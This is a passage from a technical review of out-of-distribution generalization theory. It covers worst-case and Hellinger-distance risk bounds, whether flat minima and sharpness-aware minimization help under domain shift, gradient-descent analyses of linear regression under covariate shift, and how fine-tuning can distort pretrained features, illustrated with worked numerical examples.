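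Adversarial training targets sensitivity directly. Instead of minimizing the loss on the training inputs themselves, it minimizes the largest loss within some radius r of each input. Xu and Mannor mention that two older methods, support vector machines and the lasso, amount to training of this kind. Write R_S^r(f) for the resulting worst-case source risk. If the target arises from moving each source input by at most r while keeping its label, every target example is among those that the maximum covers, and

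R_T(f) ≤ R_S^r(f).

No distance has to be added. If only the average movement W is known, at most a share W/r of the probability moves further than r, and for a loss between 0 and 1

R_T(f) ≤ R_S^r(f) + W/r.

Suppose a classifier has a worst-case source risk of 0.15 at r = 0.1. Its target risk is at most 0.15 if no input moves further than 0.1, and at most 0.35 if the average movement is 0.02 and some inputs may move much further.

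Whether a realistic shift counts as small depends on how one measures distance. A colour cast that changes each of a patch's 27,648 values by 0.05 moves the patch by only 0.05 if distance means the largest change in any value, but by 8.3 in Euclidean distance. A network trained against small Euclidean perturbations therefore has no guarantee for this colour cast, although a pathologist might barely notice it.

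### Certificates from the source losses

Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, limit the target risk without assuming anything about the inside of the model. They use the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no examples in common. For discrete data,

H² = 1 − Σ √( P_S(z) P_T(z) ).

The sum is an inner product. The square roots of a distribution's probabilities form a vector of length 1, and a small Hellinger distance means a small angle between the source and target vectors. The paper uses this geometry to find the largest risk the model could have on any distribution within a given Hellinger distance of the source.

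With the 0–1 loss, the geometry leads to a short formula. The squared length of the part of the source vector that lies on misclassified examples is the source risk. Rotating the vector by the angle arccos(1 − H²) can raise this to at most

R_T(f) ≤ sin²( arcsin √R_S(f) + arccos(1 − H²) ),

as long as the two angles add up to no more than 90 degrees. A source risk of 0.07 gives the following ceilings:

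| Hellinger distance | Ceiling on target risk |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.86 | 1 |

On a balanced task, the bound exceeds the risk of random guessing once H is above about 0.36. A colour cast found only in the target makes the bound vacuous, as it does with total variation.

The distance compares whole examples, labels included, so the certificate also covers changes in the labelling rule. But using it requires knowing or assuming a limit on H, because without further assumptions samples of images aren't enough to establish one, for the same reason that they aren't enough to establish total variation.

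For the 0–1 loss, the bound depends on the trained model only through its source risk, so two networks with equal source risk get the same bound, as they do under the HΔH-divergence. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models would get almost the same bound even though they performed very differently on sentences with subject and object swapped, because those differences appear only on the target and the bound uses only the models' source losses.

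Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026), in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization*, raise a different objection to the bound of Weber and colleagues: it holds only while the Hellinger distance is below a threshold, which restricts it to small shifts. They base this objection on the theorem's conditions, not on an experiment. In the formula above, the threshold is reached when the two angles reach 90 degrees.

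Their alternative is for recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and update an internal state. They approximate the trained network's updates by a linear system,

new state = A · old state + B · input,

and fit the matrices A and B to recorded states. They treat the domain shift as a disturbance added to the inputs. The H∞ norm of the system, the largest factor by which it can amplify a sustained disturbance, then limits how far the shift can move the state. With a single state and B = 1, a constant disturbance of 0.1 eventually moves the state by 1 if A = 0.9, but by only 0.2 if A = 0.5.

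Since A and B come from the trained network, two networks with the same source risk can have different bounds. Termehchi and colleagues also use the analysis to make a trained network amplify disturbances less, without retraining it. But the amplification factor describes the linear approximation, so it bounds the real network's error only if the approximation remains accurate on the shifted inputs.

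## Does a flat minimum mean lower error on the target?

Zou and colleagues use the sharpness of the minimum where training ended to bound the robustness constant ε, which is how much the loss varies within a cell. They do this to avoid needing target data.

The idea that flat minima generalize well dates back to at least 1994, when Hochreiter and Schmidhuber became the first to adapt gradient descent to search for them, according to *Flatness and Generalization* (2026). Interest grew after Keskar and colleagues observed in 2017 that larger training batches tend to increase both sharpness and error on new data, as *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) describes. The usual intuition is that new data shift the loss surface slightly, and if the minimum is flat, a small shift raises the loss only slightly. In a different domain,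 however, the surface may have a different shape altogether.

### Curvature and its dependence on scale

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. At a minimum the slope is zero, so moving the weights by a small vector v raises the loss by about ½ vᵀHv. The trace tr(H) is the sum of the curvature over all directions. If every weight moves at random with variance s², the expected rise in loss is about ½ s² tr(H), so a smaller trace means a flatter minimum.

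This measure has a flaw, which a network with one hidden unit is enough to show. The network computes u · max(vx, 0) for positive inputs x with a mean square of 1, and the correct output is x. The expected squared loss is (uv − 1)², so every pair of positive weights with uv = 1 is a perfect fit and computes the same function:

| u | v | Hessian trace, both weights | u² × second derivative in u |
|---|---|---|---|
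| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 200 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 20,000 | 2 |

Dinh and colleagues made this objection in 2017, showing that rescaling can increase sharpness without limit while the function and its errors stay the same (explained in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, 2025).

The last column of the table shows a possible remedy, relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues proposed in 2021. Zou and colleagues use it in the form

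κ = ‖w‖² · tr(H),

where w is the weight vector of one layer and H contains only the second derivatives for that layer. Despite the name, a high κ means a sharp minimum. Multiplying the layer by 10 multiplies ‖w‖² by 100, and the compensating change in the previous layer divides the trace by 100.

The remedy works only if all the weights in the layer change by the same factor. Suppose two hidden units have output weights of 1 and uncorrelated outputs with mean square 1. Under squared loss, κ = 2 × 4 = 8. If the first output weight grows tenfold and that unit's output shrinks tenfold, the function is unchanged but κ rises to 101 × 2.02 = 204.

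### What relative flatness measures

For a model with a single weight, f(x) = wx, and squared loss, the second derivative of the loss is 2x² with respect to the weight and 2w² with respect to the input. Multiplying the first by ‖w‖² = w² gives κ = 2w²x², which is the second multiplied by x². The factor ‖w‖² therefore converts sensitivity to the weights into sensitivity to the input.

Petzka and colleagues proved a more general version, which Zou and colleagues restate. Let φ be the vector of m features that enters the layer. Replacing φ with φ + δAφ, where A is a random rotation or reflection, raises the average training loss by about δ²κ/(2m) for small δ, provided the correct labels stay the same when the features move.

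The condition on the labels matters in the earlier example with two weights, where training ends at (1, b) and x₂ is always 0 in the source. The source loss has a second derivative of 2 in the first weight and 0 in the second, so κ = 2(1 + b²):

| Starting value b | Hessian trace | κ | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 20 | 16 |

The trace is the same for all three runs. Relative flatness distinguishes them and correctly ranks b = 3 as the worst, but it ranks b = 0 above the perfect model. Rotating a source input makes its x₂ nonzero. Ignoring x₂ would be best if the label then stayed the same, but in the target the label changes with x₂.

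### From sharpness to robustness

The theorem of Zou and colleagues connects κ to ε for a restricted kind of network,

f(x) = (1/√d) Σ wᵢ max(aᵢᵀx, 0),

with d input coordinates and m hidden units. The vectors aᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training changes only the output weights wᵢ. The proof has four steps:

1. In each cell, take the training example with the highest loss and the nearest point at which the loss is lowest. Assume that the two are never more than a distance r apart.
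2. The slope of the loss is zero at the lowest point, so the loss rises from there to the training example by at most about ½r² times the curvature in the input. This step assumes that the curvature changes at a rate of at most L within the cell.
3. The curvature in the input is at most ‖w‖² times a sum over the active hidden units. κ contains ‖w‖² times a similar sum, and with probability p over the random vectors aᵢ the second sum is at least as large as the first.
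4. κ averages over all n training examples, but the second step concerns a single one, whose curvature could be up to n times the average. A factor n′ between 0 and n allows for this.

Together, these steps give

ε ≤ ½ r² ( [n′ + O(d/m)] κ + (4/3) L r ).

The term O(d/m) becomes small when the network has many more hidden units than input coordinates. If r = 0.1, n′ = 10 and κ = 20, the term of the bound containing n′κ is 1, which is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1. Reducing r to 0.01 lowers this term to 0.01, but requires 1,000 times as many cells in three dimensions.

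The probability p can be low. For d = 100, the theorem's formula gives p ≈ 0.92 if every input vector has length 100, but only 0.21 if every vector has length 10, a typical length when the coordinates are standardized.

The smoothness assumption also makes the number of cells grow with the width of the network, although the robustness bound is appealing in large part because it doesn't depend on model size. The loss must be smooth inside each cell, but its slope generally jumps where a hidden unit switches on, at aᵢᵀx = 0, so these boundaries can't run through the inside of a cell. In three dimensions, 100 random hidden units cut the input space into 9,902 regions.

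The first step has a more serious gap. It takes ε to be the difference between the highest training loss in a cell and the lowest possible loss there. But a target example in the same cell can have a higher loss than any training example, and those are the examples that make a shift harmful. In the two-weight example, every training loss is zero, so this difference is zero for all three runs, while the true ε is 4(b − 1)². The theorem therefore needs the further assumption that no unseen example in a cell has a loss above the highest training loss there.

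κ also describes only the point where training ends. Two optimizers that reach the same weights by different routes get the same value, and the theorem doesn't predict which minimum either of them will reach.

### When the labelling rule turns

Zou and colleagues illustrate the theory with ridge regression, which fits a linear model θ by minimizing

(1/2n) ‖Xθ − y‖² + (β/2) ‖θ‖².

The rows of X are the n training inputs, y contains their labels, and β sets the penalty on large weights. In the experiment, the inputs are Gaussian, and the source label is the inner product of the input with a vector θ₀ of length 1. The target labels use θ₀ rotated by an angle α, but the input distribution stays the same. Any distance between the two input distributions is therefore zero at every angle. In a distance-based bound, only the joint error can reflect the shift, and here it is 1 − cos α for squared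 loss.

With unlimited training data, the effect of the penalty is simple. The fitted vector is cθ₀ with c = 1/(1 + β), so the penalty shrinks every prediction by the factor c. The expected squared error on the target is

1 + c² − 2c cos α.

| Angle | c = 1 (β = 0) | c = 0.5 (β = 1) | c = 0.2 (β = 4) | c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 60° | 1 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 1 |
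| 90° | 2 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 180° | 4 | 2.25 | 1.44 | 1 |

The full fit has lower target error than the half-sized one up to about 41° and higher error at larger angles. Within this family, the best factor is cos α up to 90° and zero beyond that, which means predicting zero for every input. Choosing the penalty well therefore requires some idea of how far the labelling rule will turn.

For a given α, the increase in error from source to target is proportional to the relative flatness measure κ. With d input coordinates, κ = dc, and the increase is 2c(1 − cos α). But the source error, (1 − c)², grows as κ falls, so a model with a small increase can still have a high target error. The flattest model has c = 0, so its output doesn't depend on its input and its error is 1 on both source and target.

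The gain at large angles comes from shrinkage. The penalty adds β to the curvature in every direction, which raises the Hessian trace from d to d(1 + β), so a stronger penalty makes the minimum sharper as measured by the trace. κ falls only because the squared length of the weight vector shrinks by a larger factor, (1 + β)². Smaller predictions limit the error if the rule has changed, and calling the minimum flat doesn't explain the gain any further.

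The experiment used 50 training points, 3,000 steps of gradient descent and ten repetitions. As β rose from 0 to 2, the target loss increased less with the angle and κ fell, as Zou and colleagues had predicted. Above β = 4, the model underfitted and did badly in both domains, as they acknowledge.

### Sharpness and accuracy in trained networks

Zou and colleagues also tested the link between κ and target accuracy on image classifiers. On RotatedMNIST, they held out each of the six angles in turn as the target. In the main experiment, they trained small networks with ordinary training, Mixup (which blends pairs of examples), GroupDRO (which minimizes the worst loss over groups of data) and SWAD, using six random seeds for each method. Overall, networks at flatter minima tended to be more accurate on the held-out angle. An additional experiment with 12 seeds per method showed the same tendency.

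For two harder datasets, they used only ordinary training and computed κ from the last layer. They trained 60 networks for each of the four target styles in PACS and 18 for the tumour data from five hospitals, varying the seeds and training settings. They again report that higher sharpness was associated with lower target accuracy on both datasets.

These results support the theory only weakly. Zou and colleagues show them as scatter plots without correlation coefficients. They pooled the four middle angles of RotatedMNIST after rescaling each method's sharpness, and aligned the four PACS targets by their mean performance. With 18 independent networks, even a correlation of 0.46 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

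The plots also don't control for source accuracy, which was already a good predictor of target accuracy in the study by Vedantam and colleagues. If poorly trained networks tend to be both sharper and less accurate on every domain, κ could correlate with target accuracy without adding any information beyond source accuracy.

Confidence is another possible confounder. Zou and colleagues extend their result to a simple classifier with exponential loss. Suppose all training inputs have length 1, and a weight vector of length t classifies each of them with a margin of t. Then κ = t²e^(−t), which is 0.54 for t = 2 and 0.0045 for t = 10. Lengthening the vector from 2 to 10 makes the minimum look about 120 times flatter without changing the label the classifier gives any input in either domain. A network could therefore appear flatter simply because it trained for longer.

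SWAD, which Cha and colleagues introduced in 2021, is designed to find flat minima. It averages the weights from many steps of one training run, because an average of points around the edge of a flat region tends to lie nearer its centre. Cha and colleagues found that SWAD improved accuracy on new domains, but this doesn't show that flatness was the cause, because averaging weights can also act like averaging the predictions of several networks. According to Zou and colleagues, the theory accompanying SWAD relies on a class-wide distance and does not analyse the Hessian in detail.

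### Training for flatness

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM; Foret et al., 2021) minimizes the highest loss within a radius r of the current weights, rather than the loss at those weights. Suppose one minimum has a training loss of 0 and a curvature of 100, while another has a training loss of 0.1 and a curvature of 1. With r = 0.1, the highest nearby losses are about 0.5 and 0.105, so the SAM objective is lower at the second minimum even though the training loss there is higher.

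SAM approximates the maximum because finding it exactly at every step would be too slow. It computes the gradient g, moves the weights by r · g/‖g‖, computes the gradient again at the new position, and uses this second gradient to update the original weights. The radius r is an ordinary distance between weight vectors, so rescaling the layers changes the objective. The variant ASAM scales the movement of each weight to that weight's size.

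Schapiro and Zhao (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compared SAM and seven variants with Adam on four shifts. In the first, the target digits are rotated by 60 degrees. In the second, every pixel value is higher by 1. The third trains a forest-cover classifier on places near water and tests it on places far from water. The last predicts gender from high-school portraits, training on the oldest photos and testing on the newest. The table gives accuracy on the target for Adam, SAM and the two strongest variants:

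| Optimizer | Rotated digits | Brighter digits | Forest cover | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 25.3% | 85.0% | 69.8% | 86.4% |
| SAM | 26.1% | 93.9% | 72.3% | 87.8% |
| FisherSAM | 27.2% | 96.5% | 73.1% | 88.7% |
| FriendlySAM | 26.8% | 95.6% | 73.6% | 90.8% |

Schapiro and Zhao report an average improvement of 4.76% for SAM and 8.01% for the strongest variants. These are relative gains, equal to about 3.4 and 5.4 percentage points. The second figure is somewhat optimistic because the best variant for each dataset was chosen after seeing the target results. Almost two thirds of SAM's total gain comes from the brighter digits. On the rotated digits, SAM's advantage of 0.8 points is smaller than the variation between Adam's runs.

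SAM also ran with a higher learning rate than the Adam baseline, 0.01 compared with 0.001. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* reviews work that links sharpness to the ratio of learning rate to batch size, so some of the gain may come from the higher learning rate. Comparing accuracies cannot separate this effect from that of SAM's objective, or show that the better models had flatter minima.

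In a second experiment, the learner also received unlabelled data from a series of domains between source and target. It trained on its own predicted labels in each domain before the next. With 50 intermediate domains, Adam's accuracy on the rotated digits rose from 25.3% to 93.8%, and SAM reached 94.5%. The intermediate data helped far more than a flatter minimum. Two of the variants that need less compute did worse than Adam, at 85.1% and 89.6%.

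Schapiro and Zhao also derive a bound. When the same model is used in both domains, it has the form

target risk ≤ source risk + sampling term + sharpness on the target + C · W(S, T),

where W is the Wasserstein distance and C depends on how fast the loss can change. Sharpness here means the largest rise in the loss within the radius r. Since it concerns the target loss, measuring it takes target labels. The sampling term grows with the square root of the number of weights.

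The bound doesn't explain why SAM would help. Its assumptions already imply that the target risk is at most the source risk plus C · W(S, T), as in the earlier Wasserstein bound. Sharpness is never negative, so adding it can only loosen the bound. Even at a perfectly flat minimum, the full distance term C · W(S, T) remains. For the experiment with intermediate domains, Schapiro and Zhao note that their bound is asymptotically no better than the existing one for ordinary self-training, and that theory still doesn't explain SAM's performance.

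### Sharp minima that do well and flat ones that fail

In a large 2020 comparison, Jiang and colleagues found that sharpness-based measures correlated best with generalization to new data from the source. But Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), found weak correlations, and in some settings sharper minima did better. *Flatness and Generalization* summarizes the 2023 result as a high correlation only for specific combinations of architecture and dataset.

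This doesn't contradict the plots of Zou and colleagues, which cover a few such combinations, but it makes them a poor basis for a general rule. A developer with a new architecture cannot know in advance whether the flatter of two networks is the better choice. Finding out would require labelled target data, which the sharpness measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

Explicit constructions are stronger evidence than a weak correlation that flatness is not sufficient, because a correlation could also be weak due to noise or a poor measure of sharpness. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023), Wen, Li and Ma constructed flat minima that do not generalize. Schapiro and Zhao cite the paper for the conclusion that low sharpness does not account for all of SAM's benefits.

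*Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) finds similar failures even when the loss is convex in the weights, where ordinary gradient descent is known to generalize as well as possible. Sharpness-aware gradient descent reaches a flat minimum, but on some problems its solution generalizes strictly worse than that of ordinary gradient descent. SAM can also generalize worse, and it can end at a minimum that isn't flat at all, so good results with SAM are not automatically evidence that flatness helps.

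*Flatness and Generalization* points out that a bound based only on flatness has to cover every minimum whose Hessian trace is below some threshold. If the threshold is high enough, these minima include some with large errors, and the bound is vacuous. Bounds based on a class-wide distance have the same problem, but over a larger class.

These negative results concern new data from the training distribution. They also rule out a general guarantee that flat minima do well under shift, because no shift is a special case of a small shift. They don't settle whether flatness helps with particular shifts.

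Some theory supports this. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) links flatness to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. In its analysis, augmentations that flatten the loss around each input also flatten it around the weights, which reduces the generalization gap. The link is easy to see in a linear model, where moving an input x by a vector u changes the output by wᵀu, and some small change in the weights has the same effect on that example. But augmentation gives each altered image its original label, so the result, like the theorem of Petzka and colleagues, applies to shifts that leave labels unchanged, such as a colour cast, and not to a hospital that counts smaller clusters of cells as tumour.

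*Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that networks trained with SAM remained well calibrated under actual shifts, with confidence staying close to accuracy on several kinds of corrupted images. The paper explains this by showing that SAM implicitly favours predictions spread over more answers, which reduces overconfidence. Good calibration helps when estimating target accuracy from average confidence, as Guillory and colleagues did, but it is not the same as low error. A network with 80% accuracy and 95% confidence on target images is overconfident, yet it makes half as many mistakes as a well-calibrated network with 60% accuracy and 60% confidence.

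## What is known when gradient descent itself is analysed?

Flatness describes only the point where training ends, so it cannot explain why gradient descent reaches that point rather than another. For linear regression, one can calculate the weights and the target risk after every training step. Theorists have extended this analysis to noisy data and pretrained models, and some related results cover small neural networks.

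### The target risk after t steps

Suppose the inputs have mean zero and the correct output is a weighted sum of the input coordinates, with the same weights in both domains and no noise. Suppose also that the coordinates are uncorrelated in both domains. Such coordinates exist if the two covariance matrices have the same eigenvectors. Let sᵢ be the variance of coordinate i in the source, τᵢ its variance in the target, and eᵢ the initial error in the model's weight on that coordinate.

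Gradient descent minimizes half the expected squared error on the source. (The half removes the factor of 2 from the steps in the earlier two-weight example.) The target risk then follows in three steps:

1. If the current error in weight i is d, the slope of the loss in that direction is sᵢd.
2. A step of size η subtracts ηsᵢd from the weight, which multiplies the error by 1 − ηsᵢ. After t steps the error is (1 − ηsᵢ)^t eᵢ.
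3. An error of d in weight i adds τᵢd² to the expected squared error on the target.

Adding up the directions gives

R_T = Σ τᵢ (1 − ηsᵢ)^(2t) eᵢ².

The source risk is the same sum with sᵢ in place of τᵢ.

The formula contains the starting point (through eᵢ), the step size and the stopping time, none of which affects any distance between the domains. The target risk also depends on which domain is the source, because the source variances determine how fast training corrects each weight and the target variances determine how much each remaining error adds to the risk. Suppose both source variances are 1, the target variances are 1 and 0.01, both initial errors are 1, and η = 0.5. Ten steps reduce the target risk to about 0.000001. If the domains swap roles, the target risk is still 0.90 after ten steps, although a symmetric distance such as total variation does not change.

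Now let the source variances be 1 and 0.01 and the target variances 0.01 and 1, with the same step size and initial errors. Each step halves the first error but reduces the second by only 0.5%, and the second matters most in the target. If each weight can range over an interval of length 1, the discrepancy distance is 0.99, and the distance-based bound is the source risk plus 0.99:

| Steps | Source risk | Target risk | Distance-based bound |
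|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000004 | 0.00004 | 0.99 |

The source risk falls below 0.01 after 6 steps, but the target risk takes 460 steps to do so. Between steps 10 and 1,000, the source risk falls by less than 0.01 while the target risk falls by 0.90. The distance between the domains is the same throughout. With a step size of 1, the target risk at step 100 would be 0.13 instead of 0.37. If the second weight were correct from the start, the target risk at step 100 would be almost zero.

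An optimizer that halved both errors at every step would reduce the target risk to about 0.000001 in ten steps. But the directions in the formula stay fixed, while a network's features change during training, so this doesn't show that Muon, which learns features at equal rates, is better than SGD for networks under a shift.

### When stopping early helps

Now suppose the training set has n examples and each label contains random noise with variance σ². To keep the algebra simple, suppose also that the sample has exactly the source covariance. Training moves weight i towards the value that best fits the noisy labels, and this value differs from the correct weight by a random amount with variance σ²/(nsᵢ). Leaving out the noise in the target labels themselves, the expected target risk is

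Σ τᵢ [ (1 − ηsᵢ)^(2t) eᵢ² + (1 − (1 − ηsᵢ)^t)² σ²/(nsᵢ) ].

The first term in the brackets shrinks with training, and the second grows as the model fits the noise. A low source variance therefore does harm in two ways: training corrects the weight slowly, and it ends further from the correct value. With σ² = 1, the target risk in the example becomes:

| Steps | No noise | 10,000 examples | 100 examples |
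|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 138 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

With 100 examples, stopping after about 138 steps halves the target risk compared with training to the end. With 10,000 examples, the best stopping time is about 920 steps, but stopping then reduces the risk by almost nothing, and stopping at 138 would make it much higher. Without noise, more training always helps in this example. In general, early stopping helps a lot in directions where the noise, σ²/(nsᵢ), is at least comparable to the squared initial error.

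Source data may not show when to stop training. With 100 examples, the source risk rises only from 0.015 at step 138 to 0.020 at the end of training, while the target risk rises from 0.50 to 1.00. A small validation set from the source would probably not detect the 0.005 increase in source risk.

### Tuning a ridge penalty for a different target

Each direction has its own best stopping time, and a single run has to compromise between them. A ridge penalty β can avoid the compromise. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent leaves a share (1 − ηsᵢ)^t of the initial error uncorrected, while ridge regression leaves β/(sᵢ + β). Minimizing the risk in direction i gives

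β = σ²/(neᵢ²).

The target variance cancels. If all the correct weights have the same size, the same penalty is best in every direction and for every target covariance. In the case with 100 examples, this penalty is 0.01.

*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) proves this without assuming that the sample covariance equals the source covariance. The proof assumes that the correct weights are random, with no preferred direction. The best penalty is then the number of features per training example divided by the signal-to-noise ratio, so a developer could tune the penalty on source data alone and still get the best value for a target with a different covariance.

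Patil and colleagues warn that correct weights of this kind are unrealistic. For fixed weights, the best penalty can depend on the target and can be negative. A negative penalty makes sense if the labelling rule changes in scale. Suppose there is one feature with source variance 1, the data are unlimited, and the correct weight is twice as large in the target as in the source. Ridge regression with penalty β multiplies the source weight by 1/(1 + β), so the best penalty is −0.5, which doubles the weight. By contrast, when Zou and colleagues rotated the labelling rule, shrinking the weights reduced the target risk.

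A negative penalty can also be best under pure covariate shift, but only if there are more features than examples. In that case, the model shrinks its predictions even without a penalty, because the training inputs don't cover every direction. If the target inputs have high variance in the directions that carry much of the signal, and there is little noise, a negative penalty helps by undoing some of this shrinkage.

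The team also fitted ridge regression to MNIST digits and removed some digits from the test set. The best penalty was 1.03 with no digits removed, 0.48 without fours, 0 without threes and fours, and −0.48 without twos, threes and fours. Finding these values required labelled test data, and the paper gives no method for estimating them from source data.

Their theory describes the limit in which the numbers of features and examples grow together. The correct outputs may be nonlinear in the inputs, but the model must be linear, and the source variance in every direction must be clearly above zero. The earlier example, in which one weight never moved, violates the last condition.

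### Fitting noisy data exactly

Large networks often fit their training data exactly, including the noise. The linear counterpart is the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest weight vector that fits every training example. Gradient descent on the squared error converges to it when it starts from zero.

Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, study how a shift changes the risk of this solution. They divide the directions into k signal directions with high source variance and a long tail of directions with low variance. Under suitable conditions, the model absorbs most of the label noise in the tail, where it does little harm. If the shift multiplies the signal variances by c and the tail variances by d, the part of the risk due to noise is, up to constant factors,

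- source: k/n + n/R,
- target: c · k/n + d · n/R.

R is the effective number of tail directions, which equals their actual number if they all have the same variance. Take 60 examples and 10 signal directions, and let the shift double the signal variances and cut the tail variances to a tenth:

| Tail directions | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

The same shift lowers the risk when there are 100 tail directions, leaves it unchanged at 324, and raises it at 1,000. A distance-based bound cannot predict the decrease, because it adds a nonnegative term to the source risk.

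The derivation assumes shared directions, a linear labelling rule and inputs without heavy tails. Mallinar and colleagues also tested linear interpolators on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, which violates the first two assumptions. Blurring the test images reduced their variance and improved accuracy. Adding noise raised the variance in the tail and reduced accuracy, as the theory predicts.

The team trained three-layer neural networks on synthetic data until they fitted the labels almost exactly. The networks responded to shifts much as the linear model did only when the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples. With fewer dimensions, both kinds of shift increased the error, though the supposedly beneficial one increased it less. The network's width made no difference. Larger residual networks on CIFAR-10 also failed to follow the linear model.

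This condition probably excludes most large image networks. The tumour data from five hospitals, for example, has 302,436 training patches with 27,648 values each, or about eleven times as many examples as input dimensions. A network can have more weights than examples and still fall outside the regime where the theory worked.

### Pretraining on the source and fine-tuning on the target

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, analyse stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once. The learner trains on M source examples, then on N labelled target examples if it has any. In each phase the step size halves at regular intervals. The main assumptions are that the same weights are best in both domains and that the inputs don't have very heavy tails.

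With source data only, their upper bound on the excess target risk contains two parts. The first is the formula for noise-free gradient descent, with (1 − ηsᵢ)^t replaced by a product over the changing step sizes. The second pays for label noise and the randomness of single examples. If the domains share their directions, it is proportional to D/m, where m = M/log M and

D = Σ over learned directions of τᵢ/sᵢ + (ηm)² · Σ over the other directions of τᵢsᵢ.

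A direction counts as learned if its source variance is at least 1/(ηm), where η is now the initial step size. With η = 0.1 and m = 1,000, the threshold is 0.01. The ratio τᵢ/sᵢ, which also appears in the noise formula for ordinary gradient descent, is large when a direction is rare in the source and common in the target.

Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to constant factors, provided the signal is not too strong relative to the noise. The result therefore describes what the algorithm achieves, unlike a class-wide distance, which describes the worst model the algorithm might have returned. The result also meets the criterion set out at the start, because it changes with gradient descent's starting point and step size.

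One consequence is an exchange rate between source and target data. If the directions with high target variance also have high source variance, about N² source examples are as useful as N target examples. The team simulated less favourable cases with 200 dimensions. They kept the source variances the same but reversed the order of the largest k, so that the most important target directions had the least source variance among those k:

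- With k = 5, training on source data alone matched training on target data.
- With k = 10, source data alone left a clear gap, which a small amount of target data closed.
- With k = 20, fine-tuning needed almost as much target data as training without the source.

Combining the domains can save far more data than either exchange rate implies. In one constructed case, one important direction is easy to learn from the source and another from the target. Ignoring constants, reaching an excess risk of 10⁻⁶ takes one billion target examples alone or one trillion source examples alone, but only about 14 million source and 190 million target examples together. The fine-tuning steps must be small, so that they correct the weight that pretraining missed without fitting much noise in the others.

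In the risk formula for noise-free gradient descent, an error in one weight doesn't affect how training changes the others, but it can in a network with several layers, because different inputs pass through the same later layers.

### How fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

Developers often take a pretrained network, replace its last layer with a new one for their task, and then either train that layer alone or fine-tune the whole network. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) shows that fine-tuning the whole network can do worse on the target than training the last layer alone, even when it does better on the source.

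Adding a pretrained layer to the two-weight example shows why. The model computes a feature c₁x₁ + c₂x₂, and the last layer multiplies it by h. The correct output is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has produced the perfect feature, with c₁ = c₂ = 1. In the source, x₂ is always 0.

Training only the last layer moves h to 1, which makes the model correct everywhere. Full fine-tuning from h = 0 also changes c₁, but c₂ receives no gradient because x₂ is 0 in the source. With infinitely small steps, c₁² − h² keeps its initial value of 1. Training ends when hc₁ = 1, which gives c₁ ≈ 1.27 and h ≈ 0.79. The model then computes x₁ + 0.79x₂. This is correct on the source, but the target risk is 0.18 if x₂ has variance 4 there.

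Stopping early cannot fix this, because the last-layer weight h rises from 0 to 0.79 and never reaches the correct value of 1. Training the last layer first solves the problem, because fine-tuning then starts from h = 1 with zero source loss, so the weights do not change.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks trained with squared loss and infinitely small steps. The result assumes that the training inputs leave enough directions uncovered and that the target includes these directions. With nearly perfect pretrained features, full fine-tuning has a much higher target risk than training the last layer alone, no matter how long fine-tuning runs. If the features are imperfect, fine-tuning has the lower source risk. The proof that training the last layer before full fine-tuning solves the problem covers only perfect features.

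The experiments used much larger, nonlinear networks on ten shifts, such as from sketches to photographs and from North American satellite images to African and European ones. The pretrained models included CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions. Average accuracies were:

| Method | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
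| Last layer first, then the whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training only the last layer beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten targets. The exceptions were the re-collected versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which closely resemble the originals. Using target labels to choose the stopping time and learning rate raised the accuracy of full fine-tuning only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training the last layer alone. But with features from an older and weaker pretraining method, full fine-tuning did better on the target, 71% against 66%. Whether protecting pretrained features helps therefore depends on their quality, which the developer may not know for a new target.

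The team also measured how far the features moved during full fine-tuning on a dataset of animal photos. The average distance was 0.0188 for source images and 0.0167 for target images. Target features moved less, as predicted, but the difference is small. In the linear theory, features in uncovered directions don't move at all. Training the last layer first made both movements about 17 to 19 times smaller. These results support the recommended method more strongly than they support the exact mechanism in the theorem.

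### Learning a shortcut that the task doesn't require

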